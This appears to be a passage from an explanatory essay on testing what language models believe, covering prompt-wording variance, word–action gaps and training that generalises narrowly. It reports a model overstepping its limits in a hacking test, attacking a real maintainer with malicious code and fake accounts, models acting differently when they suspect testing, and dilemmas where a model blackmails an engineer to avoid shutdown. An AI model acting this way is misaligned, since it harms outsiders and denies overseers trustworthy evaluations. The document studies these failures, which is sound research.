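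To measure how much the wording matters, the tester scores each agreement as 1 and each disagreement as 0. The variance of the 200 scores is 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.2475, for both models. Part of this variance comes from differences between the wordings, and the rest from differences between tries with the same wording.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement under clinical wordings | 95% | 55% |
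| Agreement under everyday wordings | 15% | 55% |
| Average agreement | 55% | 55% |
| Variance between wordings | 0.16 | 0 |
| Variance within wordings | 0.0875 | 0.2475 |
| Share of variance due to wording | 65% | 0% |

The 0.16 is the square of 0.40, the distance between each of Model A's wordings and its overall average. Dividing 0.16 by 0.2475 gives about 65 percent.

In real results, even if wording made no difference to Model B, some batches of twenty would come out at 45 percent and others at 65 by chance, so wording would seem to account for about 4 or 5 percent of the variance. The tester should therefore ignore shares of that size.

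The spread also affects how far to trust the average. If the ten wordings are a sample of the many that callers might use, Model A's margin of error on 55 percent is about 30 points either way, because the tester has in effect seen only ten cases. The margin would be about 7 points if the 200 answers were independent. Testing more wordings would narrow it, but asking each one 2,000 times instead of twenty would hardly help.

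If wording accounts for a large share of the variance in a model's answers, that shows that wording matters but not why. A model that said yes to everything would say that cracking your knuckles is harmless when asked whether it is harmless, and that it causes arthritis when asked whether it does. Wording would account for all of the variance, even if the model had no belief about knuckles. The tests for relevance, use, return and resistance are still needed to tell whether the wording activated a belief or changed the answer in some other way.

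Model A's average doesn't describe its belief, because no wording leads it to agree about half the time. The average also depends on the mix of wordings. It would be 87 percent if nine callers in ten used clinical terms, and 23 percent if one in ten did. The charity can still use an average to forecast how many callers will hear the wrong answer, as long as the mix of wordings in the test matches the mix in its calls. Model B's average does describe its belief, because it describes every row.

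Pooling answers can also hide the problem. If a tester repeatedly drew 100 of Model A's answers at random from all ten wordings, the percentages would mostly fall within 5 points of 55, and Model A would look about as consistent as Model B. Ward and colleagues used a similar method when they sampled answers to 100 questions about gay rights and related issues 100 times. GPT-4's scores varied least, which shows that its total was stable but not that it answered each question the same way every time.

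The variation in Model A's answers does not prove that it has no view, because its answers are more predictable than Model B's. Someone who knew which wording a caller had used could guess Model A's answer correctly 90 percent of the time, by expecting a yes to clinical wordings and a no to everyday ones. With Model B, they could be right at most 55 percent of the time. Model B is more likely to have no view, although it may instead be uncertain. Asking it for a probability would help to settle which.

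We don't usually draw the sceptical conclusion about people either. Question order changed many Americans' answers about communist reporters, but on Zaller and Feldman's account they still had lasting considerations to answer from. Some variation does come from having no belief, as when a model guesses at a hard question and the order of the options affects its answer. Such a guess should fail the test of use, because the model would have no belief to carry into the pianist's routine.

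Model A accepts p when people ask in clinical terms and rejects it when they ask in everyday terms. An accurate report includes both results, because saying simply that the model believes p, or that it believes the opposite, is misleading.

### When asking and acting come apart

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

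In the worst run, Mythos 5 treated a stranger's software project as part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model had described the maintainer as a simulated "persona", so the obvious explanation was that it mistakenly believed the maintainer wasn't real.

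In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI tested this explanation by giving the model better information. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They also added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. From each version, they either let the model continue working, with a tool that simulated the internet, or asked it directly about the situation. The instances that acted and those that answered questions therefore had the same weights and the same account of events, and differed only in what followed the summary.

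With about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Someone who had only asked Mythos 5 about the attack would have expected it to stop. Five of the six other models compared also frequently continued the attack in conditions where they said it would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning showed more awareness that it might be in a test of its conduct.

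The size of the gap between a model's words and its actions depends on the question asked. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether an attack would harm a real person, they found a clear gap in only three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The other models' actions were the same in both comparisons, so their answers to the two questions must have differed. A tester should therefore ask in several ways, so that the result doesn't depend on one wording.

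Activation could explain part of the gap. A question about harm prompts the model to consider harm, while an unfinished hacking task may not. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 percent of the runs with attacks included written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs with attacks, the models may have failed to use a belief they would have confirmed if asked, like the friend who tried to switch on a computer during a power cut.

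That can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 often considered whether the maintainer was real and then reasoned its way to the conclusion that it wasn't. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked about this. In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though human programmers who use Claude keep such files too. In about a third, it reasoned that the exercise had to be solvable and so its designers must control the maintainer, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. All the bad arguments favoured the conclusion that let the task continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and rule out a simple lack of ability, because less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these arguments.

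In the runs with 16 clarifications, the researchers put a direct question to Mythos 5 after each turn. As the task went on, it became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated, although it had found no good evidence for this. That looks more like a belief change caused by the model's own reasoning. It also means that the gap between the model's answers and its actions depends on when the tester asks.

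The model may instead have accepted that the maintainer was real but given this too little weight. Sixteen facts about the situation stopped none of the runs, but the same facts with an instruction not to attack stopped 22 out of 25. If the model had lacked only information, the facts alone should have stopped more runs. This would be a failure of values or priorities, which a list of the model's beliefs would miss.

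The effect of a cue also depended on when it came. *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (Infobae, 2026) reports the results of Anthropic's own replays. When the model's notes included a warning about real people before the attack began, it started the attack in 13 percent of runs, down from 83 percent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2 percent of replays, and in 5 percent when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this "momentum". An access table for Mythos 5 would therefore need separate rows for planning an attack and for being halfway through one. AISI's clarifications came at the later stage.

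These experiments covered only hacking exercises, and another model classified the results. Preparing an attack also counted as continuing it. But they are still a good example of how to compare words with actions, because the system was in the same state when the researchers asked it the question and when they gave it the task.

### Signs of a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently, as a person might during an inspection. Signs of a test are an incidental cue for a question of fact such as p, because they aren't evidence about knuckles. They can be relevant to a choice of action, though, because attacking a simulated person harms nobody.

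Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two suspicions a model may have during a test, which can distort the result in opposite directions. If the model thinks it is in a simulation, it may do things it would not do to real people, and the test will exaggerate the danger. If it thinks someone is checking its behavior, it may behave better than usual, hiding the danger.

The researchers ran into both problems when they put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether the behaviour in the incident was unusual. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. Anthropic's later models did so far less often, in 1 percent of runs for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But those models also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested, so it's unclear how much of the drop reflects better behaviour. OpenAI's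 GPT-6 Astra delivered an attack in 32 percent of runs, but in 89 percent it also stated, correctly, that the results of its actions were fabricated.

GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, never delivered an attack in these exercises, although it often continued the attack in replays of the original incident. When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as barriers to opening an account, rather than harm or the limits of the task. Its lack of attacks here is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave where an attack is easier.

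Asking can also bring out a suspicion that played little part in the task. In 2 percent of runs, Mythos 5 considered in its written reasoning that the exercise might be a test of its conduct. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it said it was such a test 45 percent of the time. The question may have brought out something the model had already noticed, or prompted it to work out the answer on the spot.

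Anthropic's audits of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, used tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, investigators judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36, 35 and 32 percent for three earlier models. Discussing these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

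An audit can understate how often a model misbehaves if the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of the scenarios it takes for tests and in 10 percent of the others. If it takes 43 percent of audit scenarios for tests, the audit will find misbehaviour in 6.6 percent of them, while the rate in real use could be 10 percent. If the two rates were reversed, the audit would overstate the danger.

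To measure this effect, a tester can treat signs of a test as one more cue and run matched versions of each scenario with and without them. Sorting transcripts by whether the model noticed the test is not enough, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also be the most tempting ones. Removing the signs is hard, and counting how often a model mentions a test will miss cases where it noticed one without saying so. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to tell from its output what it has noticed.

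A model that says its surroundings are simulated may be wrong, as Mythos 5 was about the maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models made such statements in 0.76 percent of the company's real internal traffic. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

### Training that changes only some rows

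Developers who find a bad result in a test usually train the model again, but this may change its behaviour only in conditions like those of the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted temptations very similar to the test's dilemmas. Misconduct on the test fell only from 22 to 15 percent. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3 percent, and a larger set of such transcripts reduced it to about 1 percent. Yet this training did not reduce misconduct in separate audits of other situations. An evaluator who had used only the dilemmas would have thought the problem was solved.

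Kutasov and colleagues had more success with training that looked less like the test. They used conversations in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. This produced the same improvement on the test with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better in the audits. In another experiment, they cut blackmail from 65 to 19 percent by training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and stories about well-behaved AIs, although the stories were not about blackmail.

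They attribute the original failures to Claude's earlier safety training, which was nearly all chat and so taught the model how to behave in conversation but not when working with tools on its own. Consistent with this, adding tool descriptions to the training conversations improved behaviour on the dilemmas, even though the model did not need the tools. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a similar cause for the gap in Mythos 5, whose training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not check because they had no access to the details of its training.

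Training changes the weights, so a lasting change in the model's dispositions is a change in beliefs or values on any account. But training can leave some rows of the table unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the Claude persona. An evaluator who wants the model's view of its own values should ask both questions and report the answers separately.

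Anthropic was still having trouble with this at the end of 2026. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Evaluators can allow for this by keeping some conditions secret from the people who train the model, because a good score on prompts used in training is weak evidence about the rest of the table.
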